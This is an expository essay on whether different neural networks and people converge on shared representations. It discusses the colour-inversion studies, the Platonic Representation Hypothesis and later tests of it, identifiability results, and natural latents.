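A and B could both sort all five fruits correctly despite their different structures, because a line at x = 2.5 separates the citrus fruit from the red fruit in A, and a line at x = 3.5 does in B. The difference would show only if someone asked another question, such as whether an orange is more like a lemon or a tomato.

Asking a network enough questions does not always reveal its structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that differ in structure but give effectively the same output for every input they can receive. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Running either one on every pixel draws a single picture, in this case a skull.

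The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by looking at fifteen at a time and choosing the parents of the next batch. Nobody set out to make a skull. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues kept the same layout but started from random connection weights. They trained it to copy the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

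Because the input is just a position, one can draw each neuron's activity across the whole picture to see what it contributes. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork in which left-right symmetry seems not to appear until the final layer, after twelve layers of processing.

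Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture in ways that had no recognisable meaning. The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other.

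Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the two networks differ only in code, as the rotated lemons and limes do. They still found the disorder when they looked at the trained network along other axes and changed its weights in random directions. There is also a geometrical reason to doubt that the difference is only in code. Where a layer treats the two halves of the face alike, a pixel by the left eye and its mirror image by the right eye get nearly the same vector. In the trained network's inner layers, the two vectors are not close, and a rotation could not bring them together because it preserves distances.

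The experiment establishes that networks can behave alike but differ in internal structure, since one clear case is enough to show this. It is weaker evidence about how networks are usually structured. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain, and they analysed only two other pictures in similar depth. Learning that skulls in general are symmetrical does not help a network that has to draw only one skull. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls, which might make the network unify the two sides or might just produce more patchwork.

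It is also unclear why the Picbreeder network is so orderly. People chose the pictures, the network grew from a small one, and symmetry appeared in its ancestry long before the skull did; any of these could have contributed. An earlier experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same evolutionary method but gave it the finished pictures as targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, so the lack of a fixed target may have mattered more than the method.

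For large language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd failures. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They reply that a model may learn to give the right answers while remaining fractured inside, as the copied skull shows. That is possible, but if failures support the hypothesis and successes do not count against it, a fair test would require examining the models' internals.

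A hidden difference of this kind may still matter later. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes it as a case where two representations are equivalent in everything observed but disagree under intervention, that is, when someone changes part of the system. Learning also changes a network. If both networks were trained on new evidence that some skulls have wider mouths, the Picbreeder network might correct the mouth neatly, while the other might spoil the rest of the face. Kumar and colleagues expect something like this, though altering weights by hand is only indirect evidence of how a network would learn.

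### Could one person's red be another's green?

If two networks can draw the same skull so differently, perhaps two people can also call a tomato red while having different experiences of it. John Locke discussed a version of this possibility in the seventeenth century. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, describes two people whose colour experiences are systematically inverted, so that a tomato looks to one as fresh grass looks to the other. Both learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, so they use it for the same things and stop at the same traffic lights. If such a pair is possible, people's behaviour does not establish what their colour experiences are like.

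The inversion would not make either person's percepts arbitrary in a harmful way. Both would notice a tomato ripening, and both could misjudge a tomato and discover the mistake. They would only be using an unusual code, like the upside-down thermometer.

The usual reply is that an inversion would show up in judgements of similarity. Let d(a, b) be how different colours a and b look to an ordinary person, and let f be the inversion, so that f(red) = green. The inverted person will make the same judgements as everyone else only if

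d(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b)

for every pair of colours. Suppose that there were just four colours, spaced evenly around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Swapping red and green would then leave all six distances unchanged, and nobody could detect it.

Human colours are less symmetrical. In *Color for Philosophers* (1988), C. L. Hardin used such asymmetries to argue against the inverted spectrum. A darkened yellow turns brown or olive and hardly looks yellow any more, while a darkened blue is still plainly blue. If someone's yellows and blues were swapped, a lemon in deep shade would look to them as navy does to other people. They would find the shaded lemon much more like a brightly lit one than others do, and a careful experimenter could notice the difference.

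This reply works against swaps among the familiar colours, but it does not rule out a person whose experiences are unfamiliar to the rest of us and stand in the same relations to one another as ours do, with an equivalent of brown in the right place. The reply also depends on how irregular human colour similarity is, which experimenters can measure.

### Matching colours without their names

A researcher testing for inversion cannot assume that one person's red corresponds to another's. But representational similarity analysis assumes this when it compares the red–pink distance in one system with the red–pink distance in the other. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) removed the labels and used a program to find the correspondence from the distances alone.

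Kawakita and colleagues collected judgements online from 426 people with ordinary colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind. They checked the second group with a version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for numbers in patterns of coloured dots. Participants rated how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. No participant judged more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and worked out a map of the colours for each group.

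The program then looked for the assignment between two maps that best preserved the distances. It minimised

Σ (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub>Γ<sub>jl</sub>

where D<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between colours i and j on one map and D′<sub>kl</sub> the distance between k and l on the other. Γ<sub>ik</sub> is the weight the program gives to matching i with k. Matching two colours that are close together with two that are far apart makes the sum larger. Only afterwards did the researchers look up which colours the program had matched. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison.

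| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with ordinary colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Both colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Many of the 93 colours are close neighbours, so when the correct colour is among the best three or five matches but not first, the error is often small. The groups' ratings were also noisy. Even if each of the 128 people had judged 162 pairs, each pair would have received fewer than five ratings on average. Given that noise, the groups with ordinary vision match well, and a group-wide swap of red and green would be hard to reconcile with that match.

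The colour-blind groups matched each other but not the groups with ordinary vision, probably because reddish and greenish colours lie close together on the colour-blind groups' maps. In one comparison between a colour-blind group and a group with ordinary vision, the distances on the two maps still had a correlation of 0.66, so the overall arrangement was similar even though the program could not match the individual colours.

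These results are about groups, and an average can hide one person with inverted colours among 128. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each. Zimnicki and Rogers came closer to matching individuals in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*. They fitted a separate map to each participant's judgements of 58 colours and used it to predict that person's other judgements. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, one of Kawakita's co-authors, also reports people whose colour experience falls between the usual groups, according to Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026). He finds similar patterns across ages and cultures, despite differences in colour words. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), on a study of children, likewise suggests that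 human colour experience may be more universal than people had thought.

### A language model's colours

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to compare people with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the main test, the models received the codes that web designers use for colours and rated how different each pair was, without seeing the colours. The researchers also included two standard ways of measuring colour, RGB and LAB. RGB gives the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen, and LAB arranges colours so that the distances between them roughly match how different they look.

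| Compared with people with ordinary colour vision | Spearman's correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB's correlation with people is nearly as high as GPT-4's, but its matching result is close to chance. A system can get a high correlation by putting greens near greens and far from reds, but the matching program can tell one green from another only if the finer distances are also right. The program might also miss a good match, because it searches from many random starting points and cannot guarantee finding the best one.

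GPT-4's 91.4% comes from a comparison with the average of all 426 people with ordinary vision, which is much less noisy than the average of a group of 128. It therefore does not show that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like each other. The model had also learned largely from English text, and the participants came from an English-speaking region, so a shared culture may have raised the score. The match was slightly lower when GPT-4 was given patches of colour instead of codes.

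If a model can produce human-like judgements from codes, people in the human experiment may also have answered partly from what they know about colours instead of how the colours look. Kawakita and colleagues accept that their maps may reflect some knowledge of this kind. But colour-blind people grow up hearing the same talk of red tomatoes and green grass, and their maps still differ from those of people with typical colour vision. So the judgements must depend on more than what people have learned to say.

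In both experiments, the structure comes from answers rather than internal states. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-4's colour vectors at the time, so the model might have produced human-like ratings from a very different representation, just as the trained network produced the skull.

### Whether structure fixes the felt quality

Some philosophers think that a colour experience gets its character from its relations to other experiences. Holger Lyre, quoted in Infobae, says that each experience depends on all the others. The asymmetries of colour support this view. If every colour has a unique position among the colours, no other colour could take red's place, and it becomes less obvious what it would add to ask whether two people's reds *really* feel the same.

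Kawakita and colleagues are more cautious, treating matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They cite GPT-4 as a reason, since they do not claim it is conscious just because its ratings match. Allen makes the same point about language models. He also mentions philosophical zombies, imaginary people who act exactly like everyone else but have no experiences.

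GPT-4 gives good reason to doubt that anything with the right structure has colour experiences. It doesn't undermine the more modest claim that *if* a system has colour experiences, their structure determines which ones. Under that claim, two people with the same structure would see the same red, but a machine with that structure might feel nothing.

The modest claim has its own difficulty. If each colour depends on its relations to all the others, a difference anywhere in the structure changes every colour. People with normal vision disagree about which light is pure green, so their structures probably never match exactly, and no two of them would have the same experience of anything coloured. A defender can say that nearly the same structure gives nearly the same experience. This seems sensible, but it makes sameness of experience a matter of degree, and the defender then has to say which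 differences in structure matter most.

Similar brain activity does not settle whether two people experience a colour alike either. Andreas Bartels and Michael Bannert recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people and found it similar enough across brains to predict which colour a person was looking at. Bartels says in Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* that the finding cannot show how it feels to see red.

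Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose structures cannot be matched must have different experiences. This may be true of their colour experience as a whole, but it does not follow that they experience every colour differently. A person who confuses red with green might still see the sky exactly as others do. The matching program assigns all 93 colours together, so errors in matching the reds and greens could also cause errors in matching the blues.

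## Reasons to expect different learners to converge, and reasons not to

People with ordinary colour vision arrange the colours in much the same way, although nobody taught them to. This might be because they have similar eyes or because they live in the same world. If sharing a world is enough, then machines with different designs and inputs should also come to represent things alike as they improve, which AI researchers call convergence.

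The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which conjectures that neural networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images, text or some other kind of input. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and a good enough network learns to model what casts them.

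The reasoning has four premises:

1. One world produces all the data.
2. Each learner's data contain enough information about that world.
3. Learning to predict well leads different learners to the same probabilities.
4. Those probabilities fix a learner's representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation.

If any one of these fails, good learners may still differ.

### From one world to one set of distances

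*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the first premise mathematically. It assumes that all observations come from one hidden space, and that a separate function for each modality turns points in that space into pictures, sentences or sounds.

Huh and colleagues work out what would follow in an idealised world made of separate events. Each learner gets its own record of every event, such as a photograph or a word. It practises telling pairs of records that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under some further conditions, the best possible learner ends up with vectors f for which

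f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance.

Suppose that lemons and limes each make up a tenth of a greengrocer's sales. By chance, a lemon would come just before a lime in 1 of every 100 pairs of neighbouring sales, but it actually does so in 4. The ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2. One learner sees photographs of the sales and another reads the till receipts. Each picture corresponds to exactly one word, so both learners find the same ratio for every pair of goods. Their vectors therefore have the same dot products, so one set is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other.

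The result depends on that one-to-one match. If the till prints "citrus" for both lemons and limes, the reader has one vector where the viewer has two. Real photographs also vary by chance, so one lemon can produce many different images. Huh and colleagues accept that real observations lose information, and they offer the representation they derive as only one candidate for what networks converge on.

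They suggest a weaker claim for realistic cases, that the information two learners' inputs share limits how alike their representations can become. This limit can be severe. On the conveyor belt described earlier, colour and weight were only loosely related. A learner with only a colour sensor and a learner with only scales would share 0.12 bits per fruit, although colour alone carries a full bit. Longer training would not raise that figure.

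### Organisms that live in different worlds

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that animals in the same place live in different worlds. He called the world as it exists for one kind of organism, given its senses and needs, its *Umwelt*. His best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is the tick. Only the smell, warmth and feel of a mammal matter to it. A tick waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and then drops. It senses by warmth whether it has landed on an animal, and finds a patch without hair by touch.

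The tick's senses leave most facts about a deer out of its data, so the second premise fails for it. Even with better senses, its needs would lead it to perceive the deer differently from other animals. Uexküll described an oak that gives a fox shelter among its roots and an owl a perch in its branches, and that a forester sees as timber. All three could have excellent eyesight and still have no reason to group trees the same way.

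None of this makes the tick's percepts arbitrary. They change when a mammal arrives, and the tick's sense organs and way of life explain why its percepts differ from ours. The tick can also be wrong. If it drops onto something cold, it has missed its prey and has to climb up again.

Huh and colleagues can accept nearly all of this. They limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and they expect a system with one narrow task to take shortcuts that may have little to do with reality. The disagreement is about broadly capable perceivers with different senses. Touch and sight both convey shape, for example, but only sight conveys colour.

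In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, on gaining sight, could tell shapes apart by looking. Huh and colleagues predict that the person could not do so at once but would soon learn to match seen shapes to felt ones. They cite a study of children who gained sight through surgery and quickly learned to make this match. The result supports convergence on what the two senses share, such as shape, but touch would never have taught the children what red looks like.

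### Three pressures towards the same solution

Even learners with the same data might find different ways of predicting it. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to think that learners have fewer options as they improve.

One reason to expect different learners to converge is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Grimm and colleagues' result about planning models has the same form, as do the simulations in which changing goals favoured percepts that preserved order. Another reason is capacity. Two large networks can both reach the best representation, whereas two small ones may each get as close as they can and still end up with different representations. Finally, a large network could fit its data in many ways, but training tends to favour simple ones.

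The argument for convergence needs all three of its conditions: many tasks, high capacity, and a preference for simple solutions. Extra tasks determine what information a representation must keep, but not how to store it. A network could scramble its vectors and still perform every task, provided its later stages could undo the scrambling. Only a preference for simple solutions would rule this out. Higher capacity helps only if there is one best representation and training can find it.

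The two networks that drew the same skull give some reason for doubt, because training did not find the tidy solution that their shared architecture allowed. But one toy problem does not show that the bias is generally weak.

### Why simplicity depends on the learner

An older difficulty concerns what counts as simple. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". With 2030 as the date, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Suppose a machine has seen 100 emeralds, all before 2030 and all green, and therefore all grue. In NARS, "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" would both have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.99. Yet for an emerald that someone first examines in 2031, one statement implies that it will be green and the other that it will be blue.

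Both hypotheses fit the observations equally well, so the prior determines which one is more probable under Bayes' rule, as it did with the light and dark cards.

Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But if "bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date. Goodman's own solution was that people are entitled to rely on "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many past predictions, while nobody has used "grue" in this way.

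A defender of convergence can answer that a grue detector needs a clock, because it must switch from detecting green to detecting blue at a set time, while a green detector does not. This is true whatever words the detector's owner uses, and it is a good reason to expect animals and cameras to detect green rather than grue. But the answer relies on how the detector is built, so the categories still depend partly on the perceiver's body and past. Similar things will be simple for networks with similar designs, and the networks' agreement may partly reflect their engineers' choices.

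New evidence can remove any particular mistake of this kind. A machine that expects emeralds to be blue in 2031 can correct itself when it sees a green one. But someone could then define a new version of "grue" with a later date, so no amount of evidence rules out all the alternatives at once.

### When equal predictions fix the representation

Suppose, then, that two learners do reach the same probabilities. Mathematicians say that a representation is identifiable if those probabilities determine it, apart from some harmless freedom. The result behind the fourth premise covers networks that give each input x a vector f(x) and each possible answer y a vector g(y). The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). This covers many image classifiers and the language models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Comparing any answer y with a fixed reference answer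 y₀ gives

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose the possible answers are lemon, lime and orange, and the vectors have two entries. For one picture, two networks both give log odds, relative to lemon, of 2 for lime and 4 for orange. In network A, subtracting lemon's answer vector from the others gives (1, 0) for lime and (0, 1) for orange, so the picture's vector must be (2, 4). In network B, the same subtraction gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the first entry of the picture's vector must be 2 and its two entries must add up to 4. The vector is therefore (2, 2).

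The same rule converts A's vector for every other picture, by keeping the first entry and subtracting it from the second. Such rules are called linear. They can rotate, stretch or slant a set of vectors but cannot rearrange it arbitrarily. The result requires enough sufficiently different answers. GPT-2, an early language model, easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens to choose from and vectors of roughly a thousand entries.

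Even this exact result is weaker than the fourth premise may seem to imply. Two networks with identical probabilities can still differ in which fruits they represent as most alike, as system A and its stretched copy did. The result also covers only the vectors just before the answer, not the layers where the skull networks differed so much.

### Nearly equal is not enough

Two real networks never assign exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations.

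| Answer | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Car | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| Horse | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is only about 0.005 here. But the vectors depend on log odds, and the odds of car against horse are 19 to 1 in one network and 1 to 19 in the other, so the first network places the truck towards the cars and the second towards the horses.

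Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of networks in which this happens throughout. As they lengthened the answer vectors from 3 units to 18, the KL divergence between the two networks' output probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity between their two sets of vectors never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means a linear rule connects them. Training does little to prevent this, because it mainly rewards a network for giving the correct answer a high probability.

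They found a milder case in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships. In another, trained from a new random start, the trucks lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks performed equally well, but their similarity score was 0.55. This supports the theorem less than it appears to, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not close. The networks also represented each picture with only two numbers, which left little room to put trucks near everything they resemble.

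Models with close outputs do have similar representations if closeness is measured more strictly. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how differences in the logarithms of the probabilities, including those of very unlikely answers, vary from one input to another. If this distance is at most ε and the vectors have M entries, then, under some further conditions, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity ranges from 0, when the representations match, to 1, when they have nothing in common, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two entries and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart, far outside the useful range.

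The convergence argument therefore depends on learners agreeing about unlikely answers as well as likely ones. More varied tasks might produce this agreement. For example, a network that has to identify trucks in fog would benefit from learning that they look more like cars than like horses. Greater capacity may also help. In an artificial task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks were closer to each other on the stricter distance and had more similar representations.

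It may also be too much to expect all distances to match. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks agree on which attributes an object has but differ in how strongly they weight each one, with some noise added. Suppose a lemon is yellow, sour and a citrus fruit, a lime is green, sour and a citrus fruit, and a banana is yellow and sweet. If every attribute has strength 1, the lemon's dot product is 2 with the lime and 1 with the banana. If a network gives colours a strength of 1.4, the dot products are 2 with the lime and 1.96 with the banana, so the lime is still a slightly closer match. At a strength of 2, the banana is the closer match, with a dot product of 4.

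So networks whose weights differ only moderately should agree on close neighbours but not on distances in general. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this. Bangachev and colleagues also expect noise to fall with the square root of the amount of data, so a word that appears a hundred times as often should have a tenth of the noise.

### Concepts that good predictors must share

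Two learners might also share a concept without storing it in similar vectors. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two ideal Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to what they will observe but may explain it by different latent variables (quantities a model assumes but nobody observes directly). Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers.

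Suppose a fruit is equally likely to be red or green, and someone photographs it twice. A fly may or may not be sitting on it each time, purely by chance. Alice explains the photographs by the colour of the fruit, which has two useful properties:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows the colour, one photograph gives no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either photograph is enough to reveal the colour.

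A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Bob may choose any variable that fully explains the connection between the photographs. He could use the colour together with the presence of a fly in the first photograph, or the entire content of one photograph. His choice must include the colour, because the photographs have it in common. Alice can therefore recover her concept from his.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds for every natural latent and is guaranteed for no other variable. For example, Alice might explain the readings of two ripeness sensors, each right 80% of the time, by whether the fruit is ripe. Neither reading determines whether it is ripe, so redundancy fails. Bob could use the first sensor's reading as his variable, and Alice could not work out from it whether the fruit was ripe.

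Repeated observation helps to meet the condition. The majority of nine independent readings would be right 98% of the time, so two batches of nine nearly meet it, and the theorem allows for such small gaps. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or more tails. Temperature is a more familiar example. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be measured from any sizeable portion, and distant portions have little else in common.

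Besides requiring equal predictions, the guarantee applies only where natural latents exist, and they do not always exist. Even where one does, the rule for translating Bob's variable into Alice's may be as complicated as a cipher, so the result does not imply that the distances between Bob's vectors are similar to those between Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but do not prove, that learners with limited room for information will often represent natural latents directly.

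Alice and Bob must also divide their observations in the same way. Someone could put the colour from both photographs in one part and the flies from both in the other. These parts have nothing in common, so Bob needs no latent variable to connect them, and Alice loses the theorem's guarantee. This is close to Goodman's point, since the theorem assumes a division that somebody has already chosen.

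### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) extends this approach to whole systems of concepts. *Condensation*, an introduction by Abram Demski, compares such a system to a set of notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook that bears on a visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible. For example, fluid mechanics might take 20 pages and population dynamics 15, and both might rely on the same 10 pages about differential equations.

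| Arrangement | Pages for fluids | Pages for populations | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two notebooks, each including the equations | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| One large notebook | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| A notebook for each subject and one for the equations | 30 | 25 | 45 |

The last arrangement serves every visitor at least as well as the others, and it makes differential equations a separate concept. Two learners that both organise their information perfectly in this sense can each work out the other's concepts, provided they take each concept together with the more general ones above it. *A summary of condensation* shows that natural latents are the special case in which everything shared fits into one variable.

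Real data rarely allow perfect organisation, and without it, one learner's concept may correspond to a small group of the other's concepts. This matters for perception, because a tree, its branches and its leaves blend into each other in size. *Research directions in condensation* gives reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a scene would meet one of the theory's strong conditions for agreement, and treats weaker conditions as an open problem.

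The learners also have to start from the same variables. According to *Condensation*, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, so the variables are better thought of as the questions a learner cares about. The theory then gives reason to expect agreement between learners who ask the same questions, but Uexküll's fox and forester ask different ones.

### What the shared structure is about

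Even if two networks did converge, a similarity score would not show what their internal states represent. If every cow in their training pictures stood on grass, both might fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Their agreement would then be a shared mistake, like that of the physicists who reported seeing N-rays, which do not exist.

Landau and Keren therefore separate two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest reading is that networks develop similar models of the statistics in their data. The ambitious reading is that they recover the structure of reality itself, much as some philosophers think successful scientific theories do. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores support at most the modest reading. Huh and colleagues partly allow for this, since they let an "event" be anything that links observations, with no further physical meaning.

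They do not rule out that networks represent the world. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a system's states can come to be about things through learning and feedback, even if the system did not evolve. But evidence for the ambitious reading would have to include what each network has learned to use its states for.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained networks share a structure but reject the Platonic explanation. The structure might instead come from the training methods, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions in which people live on Earth. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording, so the common source of the data may be human life rather than the world as a whole.

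### What each side predicts

| Case | If the convergence argument is right | If its critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly capable networks improve | They become more alike, even across modalities | They become more alike mainly where they share data, senses or design |
| One network learns from images and another from captions | The gap narrows as captions become more detailed | A gap remains for whatever words leave out |
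| Each network has a different narrow task | They may stay different | They may stay different |
| A network learns from data that people neither selected nor described | It comes to resemble the others | It develops different categories |

Huh and colleagues also predict that larger models will invent fewer falsehoods if their training data record the world fully enough. In the tests with five-legged dogs and other altered pictures, the larger model in two open families answered as if the picture were unaltered more often than the smaller one did. A defender of the prediction could reply that the models' training data contained hardly any five-legged dogs.

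Both sides expect networks that learn from human records to become more alike, so greater likeness among today's image and language models would not settle the dispute. The last row of the table describes a better test, in which a network learns to perform many different tasks from a source such as radar or the electric sense of a fish, with no human labels or captions. Researchers could then compare how this network and an ordinary vision model represent the same objects. If the two grouped the objects alike, shared human habits would be a much less likely explanation for the similarity.

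## What trained networks show about convergence

Researchers have mostly tested convergence on networks that learned from human records, so their experiments cannot settle why the networks are alike. The experiments can still show how alike the networks are, whether they become more alike as they improve, and which of their differences are due to chance.

### The experiment of 2024

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave a vision model the pictures and a language model only the captions. They then calculated the neighbour score by comparing each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model.

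Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was close to linear. Better vision models likewise shared more neighbours with the language models, even though most of the vision models had never learned from captions. CLIP, which had learned from pictures and captions together, scored higher than the others, but its score fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with each other. Those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

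The case for convergence rested on these trends, because the scores themselves were low. One typical pair of models had a score of 0.135, so their two lists of ten shared 1.35 items on average, compared with 0.1 items for lists drawn at random.

### Searching a larger collection

A set of 1,024 pictures may include only one photograph of a sports car. A vision model might then match that photograph most closely to one of a bus, and a language model might match its caption most closely to the caption for the same bus. The two models would agree only because the set contains no closer match.

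Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by looking for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in larger pools, with up to a million pairs from Wikipedia and up to 15 million from the wider web. They mainly compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Pairs searched | Score for the ten nearest | Score for the single nearest | Chance, for the ten nearest |
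|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 | 0.01 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.0000007 |

In the largest set, the two lists of ten shared about one item for every twelve searches. Both models found closer neighbours than before, but different ones. For a picture of a car, the vision model might find a car seen from the same angle, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car seen from another angle.

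Matches might become rarer for any two models as the set grows, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test within each modality. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of items, however large the set, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35% to 45%. Scores within a modality fell by half at most, while the score between vision and language fell about fiftyfold. The vision-language score also fell with other pairs of models and with new AI-written captions of around 500 words.

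The trend with model strength weakened too. When the search for ten neighbours covered a million pairs, stronger language models scored hardly better than weaker ones. Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 pairs with 55 language models, many newer than those in the 2024 experiment. They fitted a line to the older models' results and used it to predict the newer models' similarity to DINOv2. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average every time. The line partly held up when they ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text. The only vision models in the comparison were versions of DINOv2, so similarity might start rising again if vision models improve as well.

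### Why beating chance is not enough

A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times what chance would give in a set of 15 million. The score in the small set was only about 14 times chance, so agreement relative to chance increased as the set grew.

Two models can score far above chance without agreeing on fine distinctions. Suppose both divide the 15 million items into the same 12,000 groups of 1,250, and each then picks an item's ten neighbours at random from its group. Their score would be 10/1,250, or 0.008. They might agree that a picture shows a vintage car but not on which vintage cars look alike, though 12,000 groups is still a fairly detailed set of categories. Moreover, most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues found in the larger sets were near-copies of a single photograph that their filter had missed.

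They therefore compare the score with what two models can achieve, as well as with chance. If vision and language models were arriving at the same representation, they should choose the same nearest neighbour roughly as often as two vision models do. Two vision models agree in at least one in three searches, but a vision model and a language model agree in about one in a thousand.

If the number of neighbours is always 1% of the set, the score holds steady as the set grows, and stronger language models again score higher. But 1% of 15 million items is 150,000, so the test measures only broad agreement, which Koepke and colleagues would expect from models trained on overlapping internet data. The original experiment also used about 1%, with ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

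### What longer captions add

Critics of the convergence argument predict that a gap between vision and language will remain no matter how detailed the captions are. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs and captions of different lengths, using the rank correlation of all the distances between items.

The correlation between vision models was about 0.82 for models from different families and about 0.95 for models from the same family. The correlation between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% as high as that between vision models. Longer captions raised it until they reached 100 to 250 words.

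Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the two kinds of model organise information, since supplying more information had stopped helping. Their other results support this. Each model's vectors vary along many independent directions, and a few of these account for much of the variation. The correlation between vision and language was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in each model, but 0.55 when they included all of them. Two vision models still agreed when the weaker directions were included, so those directions were not just noise. However, a 500-word caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows, so missing information may still explain part of the gap.

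Vision and language models share some fine structure as well as broad categories, even though they rarely have the same nearest neighbour for an item. Within single ImageNet classes, the similarity between the two reached 77% to 85% of the level for vision models, a higher proportion than for the whole collection.

### Scores that rise with size alone

Larger networks can also look more alike than they are. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger and colleagues identified two causes, the number of dimensions in the networks' vectors and the number of layers.

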